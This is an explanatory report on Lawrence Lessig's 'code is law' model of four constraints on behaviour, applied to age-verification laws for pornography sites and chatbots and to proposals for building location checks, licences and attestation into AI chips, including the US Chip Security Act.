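# "Code is law": Lessig's four constraints on behaviour and the governance of AI through architecture

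## What "code is law" claims: four constraints on behaviour

"Code is law" is a slogan that the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made famous in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. It means that a digital system's software and hardware regulate its users, alongside the laws that legislatures pass. A website that requires a password keeps strangers out about as well as a law against trespass would, and probably better. Lessig included this observation in a general model of regulation, in which four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture, meaning the way a person's surroundings are built. The model is relevant to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because several current proposals would build rules into chips or AI models as well as writing them into legislation.

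### Where the idea came from

Lessig did not originate the idea that code is law. In *Code version 2.0*, the revised edition of his book, Lessig (2006) credits the remark that code is cyberspace's "law" to *City of Bits* (1995) by William Mitchell, a professor of architecture, and describes much of his own book as developing Mitchell's idea. He also drew on Joel Reidenberg, a law professor whom Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, calls the most important intellectual precursor of Lessig's formulation.

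Reidenberg (1997, also cited as 1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that governments make rules about information, but that a technology's capabilities and its designers' choices also "impose rules on participants". He called these rules lex informatica, after the lex mercatoria, the customs that medieval merchants developed among themselves and that applied regardless of the local ruler's laws. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, retells his example of the web browser. Reading a paper magazine leaves no record of which pages someone looked at, but a browser keeps such a record because its makers configured it that way. Users can change the setting only if the design allows it, so the design sets a rule about personal data that no legislature passed.

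Reidenberg thought law could still influence technology, and Kaminski stresses that he wanted lawmakers to engage with technical design. She finds in his article an early form of what privacy lawyers now call privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into a system's defaults. Katyal (2026), in *Lex Reformatica*, urges lawyers and legislators to return to Reidenberg's article and update it.

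Lessig developed his version at about the same time. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998), a talk he gave in Taipei that March, set out the four constraints to argue against people he called cyber-libertarians, who believed that the internet was by nature beyond government control. Lessig replied that "the net has no nature". Engineers had built it to let users roam without showing who they were, and engineers could rebuild it to prevent this. Such a change would increase what he called regulability, a government's ability to regulate behaviour in a given space. The early internet had little regulability, and Lessig warned that a later one might have more than any place in history. The book followed in 1999, and its 2006 edition changes many of the examples but keeps the argument.

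### The smoker and the dot

Lessig draws a person as a dot in the middle of a diagram, calls it the "pathetic dot", and asks what constrains that person. Suppose the person wants to smoke. The law bans shops from selling cigarettes to anyone under eighteen and bans smoking on aeroplanes, but Lessig thinks it has fairly little influence here, since there are no police dedicated to smoking. Norms have more influence. A polite smoker asks before lighting up in someone else's car, though not at a picnic. The market constrains smokers through the price of a packet. Architecture here means the properties of the cigarette itself. A smoker can light a strong-smelling cigarette in fewer places than a smokeless one, and nicotine makes it hard to stop.

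Lessig counts nicotine addiction as a constraint even though it makes people smoke more. He seems to use the word for anything that narrows a person's choice, whether it discourages a behaviour or encourages it.

The four constraints regulate the smoker together. Each imposes a different burden (punishment, stigma, expense or physical difficulty), and a change in one can strengthen or weaken another. Lessig finds the same four online. Copyright and defamation law still apply, people who lecture others about party politics in a knitting forum get angry replies, and some sites charge for entry. Code, the software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is, takes the place of walls and distances. It determines whether a visitor needs a password, whether a visit leaves a trace and whether two people can encrypt what they write to each other.

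Lawyers have told Lessig that calling code "law" stretches the word too far. When a legislature limits pollution, it makes a deliberate judgement that citizens can recognise as one, while software need not reflect any such judgement. Lessig accepts this difference and says there are many more, but he claims only that we "learn something useful from ignoring them for a bit".

### How a lock differs from a law

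In an appendix to the 2006 edition of *Code*, Lessig compares the four constraints, which he calls modalities of regulation, and finds that architecture differs most from the others.

The constraints differ first in who carries them out. A law has no effect without police, prosecutors and courts, and a norm needs neighbours who notice and disapprove. A lock, once fitted, needs no one, and Lessig calls constraints of this sort self-executing. He illustrates the difference with the launching of nuclear missiles. In the original American design, crews in the silos had to carry out the order, and a crew that refused faced a court-martial. By Lessig's account, tests showed that this arrangement was increasingly unreliable, because each time a person had to decide whether to obey. Wiring every missile to one button on the President's desk would solve that problem, but it would also remove the last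 people who could refuse. Lessig thinks self-execution matters most for unjust rules, since whoever imposes them no longer depends on anyone's loyalty. It would also help a just rule whose enforcers are lazy or corrupt.

The constraints also differ in when they take effect. If you break into your neighbour's air-conditioned house while they are away on a hot weekend, the trespass charge and the neighbour's contempt come afterwards, whereas a lock stops you at the door. The market also constrains you at the time, because you have to pay the shop when it hands over an air conditioner of your own. But Lessig notes that most adults feel the pull of the law before they break it, much as a child who has once burned a hand keeps away from fire. The difference in timing is therefore sharp for an observer or someone who has never absorbed the rule, but may hardly exist for a well-socialised adult.

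The last difference is that a law cannot deter people who have never heard of it, whereas architecture can constrain them anyway. A lock keeps out a thief who does not know the door is locked. Much of Lessig's unease about code comes from this ability to govern people without their knowledge.

Architecture is not an absolute constraint. Burglars pick locks, and Lessig acknowledged in the 1998 talk that hackers might choose whether to obey the code, though he thought everyone else was subject to it.

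### Direct and indirect regulation

If four things constrain people, a government that wants to change behaviour has more than one tool. It can regulate directly, by telling people what to do and threatening to punish them. Or it can regulate indirectly, by changing norms, prices or architecture so that these constrain people in turn. Lessig's example is a government that wants more people to wear seatbelts. It has four routes:

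- It can pass a law that requires people to wear them.
- It can pay for education campaigns that attach a stigma to going without, and so work through norms.
- It can subsidise insurers to offer lower rates to people who buckle up, and so work through the market.
- It can require automatic belts, or a system that locks the ignition, and so work through the architecture of the car.

Only the first of these methods is direct. Lessig describes the government's problem as getting the most seatbelt use for the least cost, but he doesn't think cost is the only consideration. A legislature could deter the theft of car radios by threatening thieves with life in prison. Manufacturers could get the same result by electronically locking each radio to one car, so that it won't work in any other. The locks are more humane and may also be cheaper. But a life sentence for a parking offence would be barbaric,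 even though it would work very well at little expense because hardly anyone would risk it.

In his 1998 talk, Lessig discussed a law the FBI had proposed the previous November, which would have required manufacturers to build into every encryption product a way for government agents to read the messages. Such a law regulates companies but exposes the behaviour of everyone who sends a message. Lessig called the move brilliant, though he made clear that he was not praising its purpose. He pointed out that the American constitution gives very little protection against the regulation of business.

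His main complaint about such methods is that "Indirection misdirects responsibility." American housing is an example. Until 1948, the deeds to many houses barred sale to buyers of a particular race, and by one estimate this closed a quarter of the properties in south Chicago to African Americans. After the Supreme Court struck down these restrictions, Lessig says, local communities turned to architecture. They put highways without easy crossings between neighbourhoods, used railway tracks as dividers and drew zoning rules for the same purpose. Segregation continued, but now it looked like the sum of private choices about where to live. Anyone could read the old deeds and see who was responsible, but responsibility was harder to see with the roads, so the government got what Lessig calls "an effect at no political cost".

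Lessig does not object to indirect regulation as such, and he gives the speed bump as an innocent example. It does the same job as a speed limit by changing the road, and every driver who goes over one knows that some authority put it there, and why. Lessig wants indirect regulation to be visible to the public in this way, so he concludes that when the state acts through code, the code should in many cases be open to inspection. The FBI's Carnivore system, which sifted email traffic for the messages of a named suspect, may well have done only what a judge had approved, but its source code was secret, so the public had to take the government's word for it.

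The speed bump comparison makes software seem easier to inspect than it is, though. Anyone can see a speed bump, but even published source code is transparent only to people who can read it, as Lessig acknowledges in his definition of open code. Everyone else has to trust those people.

### A warning, and its literal reading

Lessig uses the slogan to make a demand as well as to describe how regulation works, and he illustrates the demand with two university networks. At the University of Chicago in the 1990s, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. At Harvard, only registered members of the university could connect, and the network could trace what they did. Both networks used the same underlying internet protocols, but each embodied the values of the people in charge. Chicago's provost, a scholar of free speech, thought the network should be as protective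 of speech as the First Amendment, while Harvard's administrators preferred control.

In *On liberty in cyberspace*, a magazine essay from January 2000, Lessig argues that because people write the code, people will decide how it regulates, and "the only choice is whether we collectively will have a role". If the public stays out, programmers and their employers will choose the code's values. Lessig wants constitutional values to limit what a market builds, as they already limit what Congress enacts. "Code is law" is therefore a warning about a power that has escaped the usual checks, not a claim that code should have final authority.

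Few people dispute the descriptive half. Even an essay in Cato Unbound, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, grants that few lawyers or programmers would deny that choices of internet architecture are important. The demand is more contested. An internet executive wrote to an editor that he would take the makers of software over the makers of law, as long as the former did not "carry guns and badges". Lessig answered that the man had at least noticed that companies regulate, and simply liked their regulation better. His reply is fair but incomplete, because a customer can leave a company more easily than a citizen can leave a country. How much that difference matters depends on how hard the company is to leave. Lessig makes a similar point elsewhere in the book, where he says that a small discussion forum is easy to leave, a large online service is harder, and the internet as a whole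 is hardest.

Lessig wants the public to have a say, but he also writes that "we should trust no institution of government to make such choices". He thinks that courts are unsuited to contested questions of value and that Congress has lost the confidence it would need. He admits that he does not see a solution.

In the cryptocurrency world some people read the slogan literally, to mean that whatever a program permits is allowed and nobody may undo it. Byrne, a technology lawyer, complains in *In DeFi, code is not law; code is a source of law*, an essay on decentralised finance, that Lessig meant nothing of the kind. The literal reading was tested in 2016 by The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain under the control of its token holders. It had raised about $150 million when, in June, an attacker found a bug that let the same user withdraw money repeatedly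 before the program updated the balance, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). The attacker drained 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth around $50 million at the time according to the AI Incident Database and roughly $60 million according to Fortune. The program had permitted every withdrawal, so on the literal reading the money was the attacker's. But the program also held the funds for 28 days, which gave others time to debate a response. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and left the matter to the community. On 20 July the community adopted a "hard fork", a change to the blockchain's shared rules that overrode the record. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that the fork moved about 12 million ether into a contract for refunds,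 including ether that friendly hackers had already rescued, and that roughly 85% of miners, who run the computers that maintain the chain, went along. Dissenters kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic, with the attacker's holdings largely intact, and complained, as Fortune (2016) reported, that influential backers of the fork had their own money in The DAO. A year later the American securities regulator, the SEC (2017), announced that securities law applied to such schemes whatever their "terminology or technology". The program's result stood only as long as enough of the people running the blockchain accepted it, and they disagreed over who had made the decision and in whose interest, which is the debate Lessig had said people should have.

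### Is the model too simple?

Cohen shares much of Lessig's concern but offers the most searching criticism of his four-part scheme. Cohen (2012), in *Configuring the Networked Citizen*, argues that design decisions are neither merely technical nor presumptively private, and that policymakers have to engage with the values in them. But Cohen (2021), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, calls Lessig's model a "simple, flat taxonomy of regulatory forces", each supposedly different in kind and origin from the rest. She thinks Reidenberg did better because he showed how the forces mix, by looking at how technical standards come about and asking where public authority could enter the process. She says Lessig instead described a contest between separate forces over empty territory.

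Part of this criticism seems too harsh, because Lessig calls the constraints "plainly interdependent" and points out that there would be no market without laws of property and contract. But he is mostly interested in how law can affect norms, markets and architecture, and much less in how they affect law.

Cohen's deeper objection is that digital technology has been changing legal institutions from the inside. Private online systems now settle many small disputes that courts might once have heard, and new surveillance tools have altered what police work produces and who oversees it. If she is right, law is not a fixed item on the list of four constraints, and a government choosing among its regulatory tools has itself been partly shaped by them. The seatbelt example leaves this out, because the legislature in it is unaffected by the four constraints and only chooses how to use them.

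Others have questioned a different part of the list. Grimmelmann, for example, argued that software is a separate modality rather than a kind of architecture. The scheme also predicts little. Lessig says of drug policy that nobody can deduce the net effect of the constraints in advance, and the same must be true of most policies.

Still, a checklist can be useful even if it isn't a theory. Someone who thought only about law would have read the 1948 ruling on house deeds as the end of officially backed segregation, while someone with the four constraints in mind would have looked at where the new roads were going. The model can also be used to ask why the same law works in one place and fails in another, as Lessig did in Taipei when he asked why it was so much harder to keep children away from pornography online than in a shop.

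## Age checks on pornography sites: Lessig's own example since 1996

Lessig argued in that talk that all four constraints help to keep children from buying pornography in a shop. American law requires sellers to check a buyer's age. Norms do more, because few adults, even in the pornography trade, want to sell to a child. Price also helps, since children have little money. But these constraints depend on architecture, which in a shop lets the seller see that a customer is a child. A boy could wear a false moustache and walk on stilts, but the disguise would probably fail. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) calls age in a shop "self-authenticating", meaning that customers reveal it just by turning up.

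The internet of the mid-1990s gave websites no information about their visitors' ages. Even if the same laws and norms applied online, nobody could act on them without knowing which visitors were children. This gap in the architecture kept the other constraints from working, which is what Lessig meant when he said that the early internet had little regulability.

### What the Supreme Court took for granted

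The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online or display it where they could see it. In June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down these provisions as a violation of free speech. By Lessig's account, the decision depended on the network's design. Websites had no cheap way to tell adults from children, so requiring them to keep children out would have burdened too much speech between adults. Lessig accepted this as a description of the internet in 1996, but he objected that the justices wrote as if the internet could have no other design, an error he called naturalism.

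The charge doesn't apply to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor or to Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who joined her separate opinion. She called cyberspace malleable and thought barriers that screen visitors might one day make it possible to zone adult material online, but she didn't think the technology was ready.

Lessig thought Congress could have written a better law. In *The Law of the Horse* he sketches one that would make browser companies offer a "kids mode", which parents could lock with a password. The browser would tell websites only that its user was a minor. Sites would then have to block adult material and could not collect data about the child. Two companies made about 90% of browsers, so the government would know whom to hold responsible. Adults would not have to do anything, and Lessig believed that this would satisfy the court. The scheme would have depended on parents switching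 the mode on. Later laws took a very different approach and require adults to prove that they are adults.

### From prediction to law

Lessig had predicted that the internet's design would change until users routinely had to show who they were. For a long time this looked wrong. In Cato Unbound's *What Larry Didn’t Get* (2009), a debate for the book's tenth anniversary, the policy analyst Adam Thierer observed that anonymity was still the norm online. Lessig conceded that digital certificates, which he had expected to identify users, had not become widespread. But he pointed out that companies had learned to work out where a user was, which nobody could easily do in 1995.

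In January 2023 Louisiana began to require age checks on websites where more than a third of the content was pornographic. By January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 states had such laws in force. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas version by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which lets a law restrict some speech if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. The dissenters wanted the stricter test that the court had used in *Reno*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that smartphones and streaming let teenagers reach pornography more easily than anyone could have imagined in the 1990s. He also noted that the age-checking methods Texas required were already in use. The court had stopped treating the internet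 of 1996 as the only possible one, as Lessig had asked, but it stressed the change in children's access to pornography more than the change in websites' ability to recognise children.

Lessig predicted the direction of the change better than its cause. He expected businesses to build identification systems for profit and governments to use them later. With age checks, legislators forced the change on unwilling companies. His account does fit the location technology he mentioned in 2009, which companies developed for commercial reasons and which now lets a website treat a visitor from Texas differently from one in New York.

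Britain went further and made age checks mandatory across the whole country from 25 July 2025, under the Online Safety Act.

### What happened when the checks arrived

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, measured what Americans searched for after their states passed these laws. The two largest pornography sites made a useful comparison because they responded differently. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from almost every other state that passed a similar law. XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone. The researchers took weekly data from Google Trends and used states without such laws to estimate what searches in the other states would have been if the laws had not passed. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and reran the analysis in many variants to check that the result did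 not depend on one choice of method.

Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a person's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so a user in Texas can appear to be in New York. The study's preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), also reported a 4.3% rise in searches for the word "porn".

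These figures don't show whether nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. Each percentage has a different baseline, and Google scales each search term against its own busiest week, so one change can't be subtracted from the other. Lang and colleagues think people probably watched less pornography overall. They may be right, but the figures don't establish that either. The figures also measure searches rather than visits. The team found that searches for the two sites correlated closely with actual traffic (0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos), but searches miss people who type in an address, and someone who turns on a VPN may be counted in another state.

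The most serious gap is that Google Trends does not show users' ages. The laws exist to protect children, but the fall in searches for Pornhub could come largely from adults who didn't want to upload a driving licence or found the site blocked altogether. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that the laws may obstruct adults more than children, because minors are especially good at using VPNs. That could be right, but its evidence also came from Google Trends, which cannot separate adults from children.

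The British figures are better on this point. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* (2025) reports that Pornhub's British audience fell from 11.3 million in August 2024 to 9.8 million in August 2025, while VPN use surged. Audience figures and searches are different measures, but one likely reason for the smaller fall, about 13%, is that Pornhub checked its British visitors that summer, whereas it turned most of the affected Americans away. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, counts more than 69 million age checks on 32 services, including social media and dating sites, between July and December 2025 in its *Report on the use of age assurance*.

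Ofcom also found that 8% of children who go online tried to reach pornography, according to *Ofcom Releases Annual Report on AV Usage, TikTok Probed* (2026) in AVN, a pornography trade publication. Half of those children reached only sites with age checks. Some 87% of visits lasted under 30 seconds and 65% under ten, which suggests that many children met a check and gave up.

However, a child could still have seen pornography during a short visit. Ofcom's report on the tracking, *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report*, explains that sites put the age check in different places. Until January 2026, xHamster put it inside the video, so a child could presumably look around the page first. Children who know that researchers are tracking a device may also use a different one.

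Ofcom found in October 2026 that the share of children who encounter harmful content online had not changed significantly over the first nine months of the new duties (EconoTimes, *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content*, 2026). *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) describes the same finding in terms of harm from social media. Age checks could work well on pornography sites without changing the overall share much, since most of the harmful content it covers is elsewhere.

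The British experience also qualifies Lessig's point that architecture is self-executing. An age check works on each visitor without anyone enforcing it, but someone has to make the company install it. Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 in September for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a request for information. The site introduced checks. Later that month Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, had met its duty to keep children out. Britain still has to police websites, many of them abroad, which is difficult but more feasible than policing millions of viewers.

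### Do people just go round the code?

In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), the legal scholar Tim Wu objected that people also write code to avoid the law, much as an accountant finds ways to avoid tax. His main example was file-sharing software, whose designers exploited weak points in copyright enforcement. VPNs fit his argument well because they defeat the software that works out where a visitor is. But nobody needs a VPN to visit XVideos, which has no age check. That kind of evasion is possible because states have long found it difficult to enforce their laws against foreign companies. Wu's criticism therefore explains the extra searches for VPNs much better than the larger shift between sites.

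Thibault Schrepel, another legal scholar, thinks the person Lessig calls a "pathetic dot" is less helpless than the name suggests. In the Network Law Review's *The Not-So-Pathetic Dot Theory* (2022), he argues that people who face a constraint change it in turn. For instance, smokers buy cigarettes in a cheaper state or lobby against smoking bans. He says regulators should expect this, and so keep measuring whether a rule still works and adjust it when it doesn't.

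Age checks support Lessig's argument. Users moved to other sites, Pornhub withdrew from whole states, and the industry's trade association took Texas to the Supreme Court. Legislators are now responding to these reactions. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that lawmakers in some places are discussing a ban on VPNs, which many employees need to connect to their company's network. Another option is to check age on the phone or computer itself. AVN reports that Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, wants operating systems and app stores to do more. This would bring Britain closer to Lessig's kids mode. Apple, Google and Microsoft could comply, but anyone can remove the check from open-source software, so a government that wanted to enforce even a modest rule about pornography might be tempted to stop people from installing such software on their own computers.

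Lessig's answer to this line of criticism is that a constraint need not be absolute. He claimed only that shops made pornography hard for children to get, not that they kept it from every child. In the 2009 debate he quoted his book on what he called bovinity: "Tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals." A wire fence holds most cows, even though a cow could push through it.

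This seems a good reply where VPNs are concerned, and the many visits that last only seconds seem to fit the comparison with cattle. But the quotation requires controls to be *consistently* enforced, and in the American states only one of the two biggest sites restricted access. The American results therefore show how people behave when a major site remains unrestricted, and they reveal little about how people would behave under consistent enforcement.

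### Proving one fact or showing the whole card

In January 2000, Lessig described two ways to certify facts about people online. A paper driving licence shows the holder's name, address and sex even when the only question is whether the person may drive, because there is no simple way to hide the rest. A digital certificate could follow a "least-revealing-means" rule, which would let an adult prove to a website that he was an adult without identifying himself. Or it could follow a "one-card-shows-all" rule and reveal everything it held each time. Both designs would keep children out of pornography sites, but Lessig thought that programmers would choose the private one only if customers or the law gave them a reason to.

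Louisiana came close to the private design. Lang and colleagues explain that the state and its contractors stood between the visitor and the website, and told the website only that the visitor was over 18. They call this the one state system that plausibly preserved anonymity. Most of the states that followed demanded more, such as an upload of official identification, other personal data or a face scan. Their laws included provisions for deleting the data, but a person who uploads a passport to a pornography site has to trust the site to obey. Pornhub stayed in Louisiana and said it left other states because their checks were more invasive, though a company in its position has other motives for disliking these laws. The less revealing technology was already working when most states chose not to require it.

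### Who should choose?

This record matters for an old dispute between Lessig and David Post, a law professor with libertarian sympathies. In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, Post (2000) agrees that software embodies values and that people have to choose between them, but he denies that they must therefore choose together, through politics. His best example is the English language, which shapes how people think and live at least as much as any computer network, yet which nobody wants a ministry to plan. English develops through countless individual decisions, and Post thinks software should too, with many designs for users to choose from. He suspects that much of Lessig's argument depends on assuming that the market will produce one dominant design, though he grants that Lessig would object to leaving the choice to the market even if it offered many. He also complains that Lessig says too little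 about how to restrain the collective power he wants to use.

Lessig answers that users can pick only from what companies have chosen to build. Even so, in his 2000 essay he was willing to let the market develop first, as long as the public judged the results afterwards.

Age checks are a hard case for Post. If I use slang, you remain free not to, but a site with no age check is open to every child, including those whose parents would have chosen otherwise. The variety that Post values also lets users leave a site that checks ages for one that doesn't. So there is a reasonable case for deciding collectively whether such sites must keep children out. Post's position looks stronger on how they should do it. Most American states collectively chose the more intrusive kind of check, and a ban on VPNs may come next. Lessig's kids mode would have split the decision more sensibly, with the law requiring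 the option and parents deciding whether to use it.

### Age checks reach AI chatbots

Age checks are now spreading beyond pornography. Britain is preparing to restrict social media for under-16s, and in October 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16*, on how to check that someone has reached that age. This is probably harder than checking that someone is 18, because fewer 15- and 16-year-olds have the usual documents.

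Chatbots raise the same problem on a large scale. Eight in ten British children use them, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), and both groups turn to them for companionship. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s and introduce age checks. OpenAI chose age prediction for ChatGPT and began to introduce it widely in January 2026. Its software estimates from an account's history and patterns of use whether the user is a minor. Users classified as minors get stricter settings, and adults classified wrongly can prove their age.

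Age prediction uses neither of Lessig's certificates. It is meant to work like the shop, where the seller could tell a child from an adult without asking for papers. Most adults never have to show a document, which is an advantage over the checks on pornography sites. But the company estimates age by analysing how people behave, which raises a different worry from *The Law of the Horse*. A person online usually cannot tell that anyone is watching, whereas a shopper can notice a guard who follows him around the store.

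## AI chips that enforce rules: location checks and licences in hardware

Age checks work badly when users can move to a website that has none. A rule built into a computer chip would be harder to avoid, because it would apply wherever the chip went and whoever owned it. Some researchers and American legislators want to build such rules into the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Their proposals are a form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs.

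### Why chips attract regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through its hardware. It argues that chips have four properties that make them easier to govern than data or algorithms. Its 19 authors included OpenAI staff and academics.

Large groups of AI chips are detectable. At the time, training a leading model took tens of thousands of them, and a group that size could use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can stop other people from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA method of encryption in the 1970s. Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured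 most of the advanced ones, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips. Lessig wanted to put his kids mode into browsers because few companies made those too.

Rules for high-end AI chips could leave most computing unaffected, because these chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 (0.00025%) of all chips produced in 2023. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure from earlier research.

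In Lessig's model, a ban on exporting chips is direct regulation, because it threatens the seller with punishment. A law that made manufacturers build a check into each chip would be indirect. The chip would constrain its owner, who might live where American courts have no power, just as a car that won't start until the driver buckles up constrains the driver. Sastry and colleagues come close to Lessig's vocabulary when they write of "architecting away the ability to even run certain workloads". But neither they nor O'Gara and colleagues cite him, so the comparison is this report's. The closest either paper comes to citing him is a footnote in which Sastry and colleagues refer readers to a 2008 law article by Christina Mulligan on when to enforce law through technology.

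### Finding a chip by timing its reply

The mechanism closest to use checks where a chip is. It is a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature of a chip or server that reports on or restricts its use, although some versions of the check might need only a software update. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server in a known place would send the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip would sign its reply with a private key, a secret number that no other chip has, so the signature identifies the chip. The server would also time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

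Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge. The signal had to travel both ways, which leaves at most five milliseconds for each direction. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. In optical fibre, light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The real distance is probably shorter, since cables rarely run straight and every device along the route adds a delay.

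A server in Singapore could use such a reply to show that a chip was not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A 20-millisecond reply would barely rule out the mainland if the signal is assumed to travel at its speed in fibre, which puts the chip within about 2,000 km. It would not rule out the mainland if the signal is assumed to travel at the full speed of light, which raises the limit to 3,000 km. A server in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip was not in China. Using several servers narrows down the location, because each one draws a circle on the map and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

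A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is weak evidence, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. The check is much better at confirming an honest owner's account than at finding a missing chip. O'Gara and colleagues list other open questions, including how accurate the method would be near the countries that matter most and how often it would raise false alarms. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security, so those machines could not reply.

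### Licences and signed evidence

A second mechanism, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, would make a chip stop working unless its owner kept renewing a permit:

1. A licence provider, such as a regulator, issues a digital licence for a certain amount of computation and signs it with a private key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that the owner can't alter.
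3. A meter on the chip counts the work done, for instance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor.
4. When the chip has used up its allowance, it shuts down or slows down until the owner obtains another licence.

The third mechanism is attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of what it is or what it has run. A protected part of the chip records a measurement, such as the number of operations in a training run, and signs it with the chip's private key. An outsider with the public key can then verify that the figure came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since. A company could in theory prove that it had stayed under a legal limit without showing anyone its model or data. Lessig's digital certificate for adults worked on the same principle.

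These mechanisms constrain people to different degrees. Location checks and attestation only supply information, and someone must still decide what to do about it. They increase regulability, much as a way of recognising children would have done for the early internet. A licence is self-executing in an unusually strong sense, because the chip stops working if the regulator does nothing.

Sastry and colleagues also consider a design that would require several parties to sign a very large training run before it could begin. They compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that only two or more authorised people can open together. Unlike Lessig's single missile button, this design would let several people refuse, but they admit it would also give great power to everyone with a veto.

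### What exists already

Many of the parts needed for chips that enforce rules are already on sale. O'Gara and colleagues note that ordinary computers check the signature on their basic software before they start, and that Intel sells licences to unlock extra functions on some of its processors. AI chips count their own operations, although the owner can reset the counters. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, can encrypt the data it exchanges with the rest of the computer.

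Engineers designed most of this security technology to protect a chip's owner from other people, but with location checks and licences, the owner may have a reason to tamper with the chip. Much of the research on tamper-resistant hardware concerns small devices such as smart cards. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts and needs powerful cooling, so engineers can't just seal it in a box. Even rare false alarms about tampering could disrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips.

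How secure a mechanism must be depends on who has the chips. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The scale runs from owners who would spend little on cheating and fear being caught to owners who would spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A location check may be good enough for a commercial data centre with a reputation to protect. Attestation that could support an arms-control treaty between rival states is much harder and is still being researched. Sastry and colleagues called the whole idea of enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" in 2024. Waiting has a drawback too, because changes to a chip's design can take several years to reach production, and manufacturers meanwhile sell large numbers of chips without them.

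### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have chosen the least ambitious of these ideas. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted it.

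The bill defines this mechanism broadly enough to cover both a timed signal and an inspector who visits the data centre and counts the chips. The Commerce Department would choose the method, so a bill that looks like regulation through architecture might produce ordinary inspections. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly argues that the bill should require random audits, like those used in nuclear inspections, instead of "periodic" ones. The bill also requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, which probably leaves out licensing.

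The feasibility of timed signals is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Foster wants the bill to pass, and he has neither written evidence nor public confirmation from Nvidia. Both statements could be true, since a company may know how to build something that nobody has tested on a large scale. Publicly, Nvidia has gone no further than announcing, in December 2025, optional monitoring software that customers install themselves and that can report where their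 chips are.

The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and a Senate committee had passed by October. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Negotiators might release a final text within days, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Another bill in the group would ban the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, so Congress may use both direct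 and indirect regulation in the same act.

### Who could switch the chips off?

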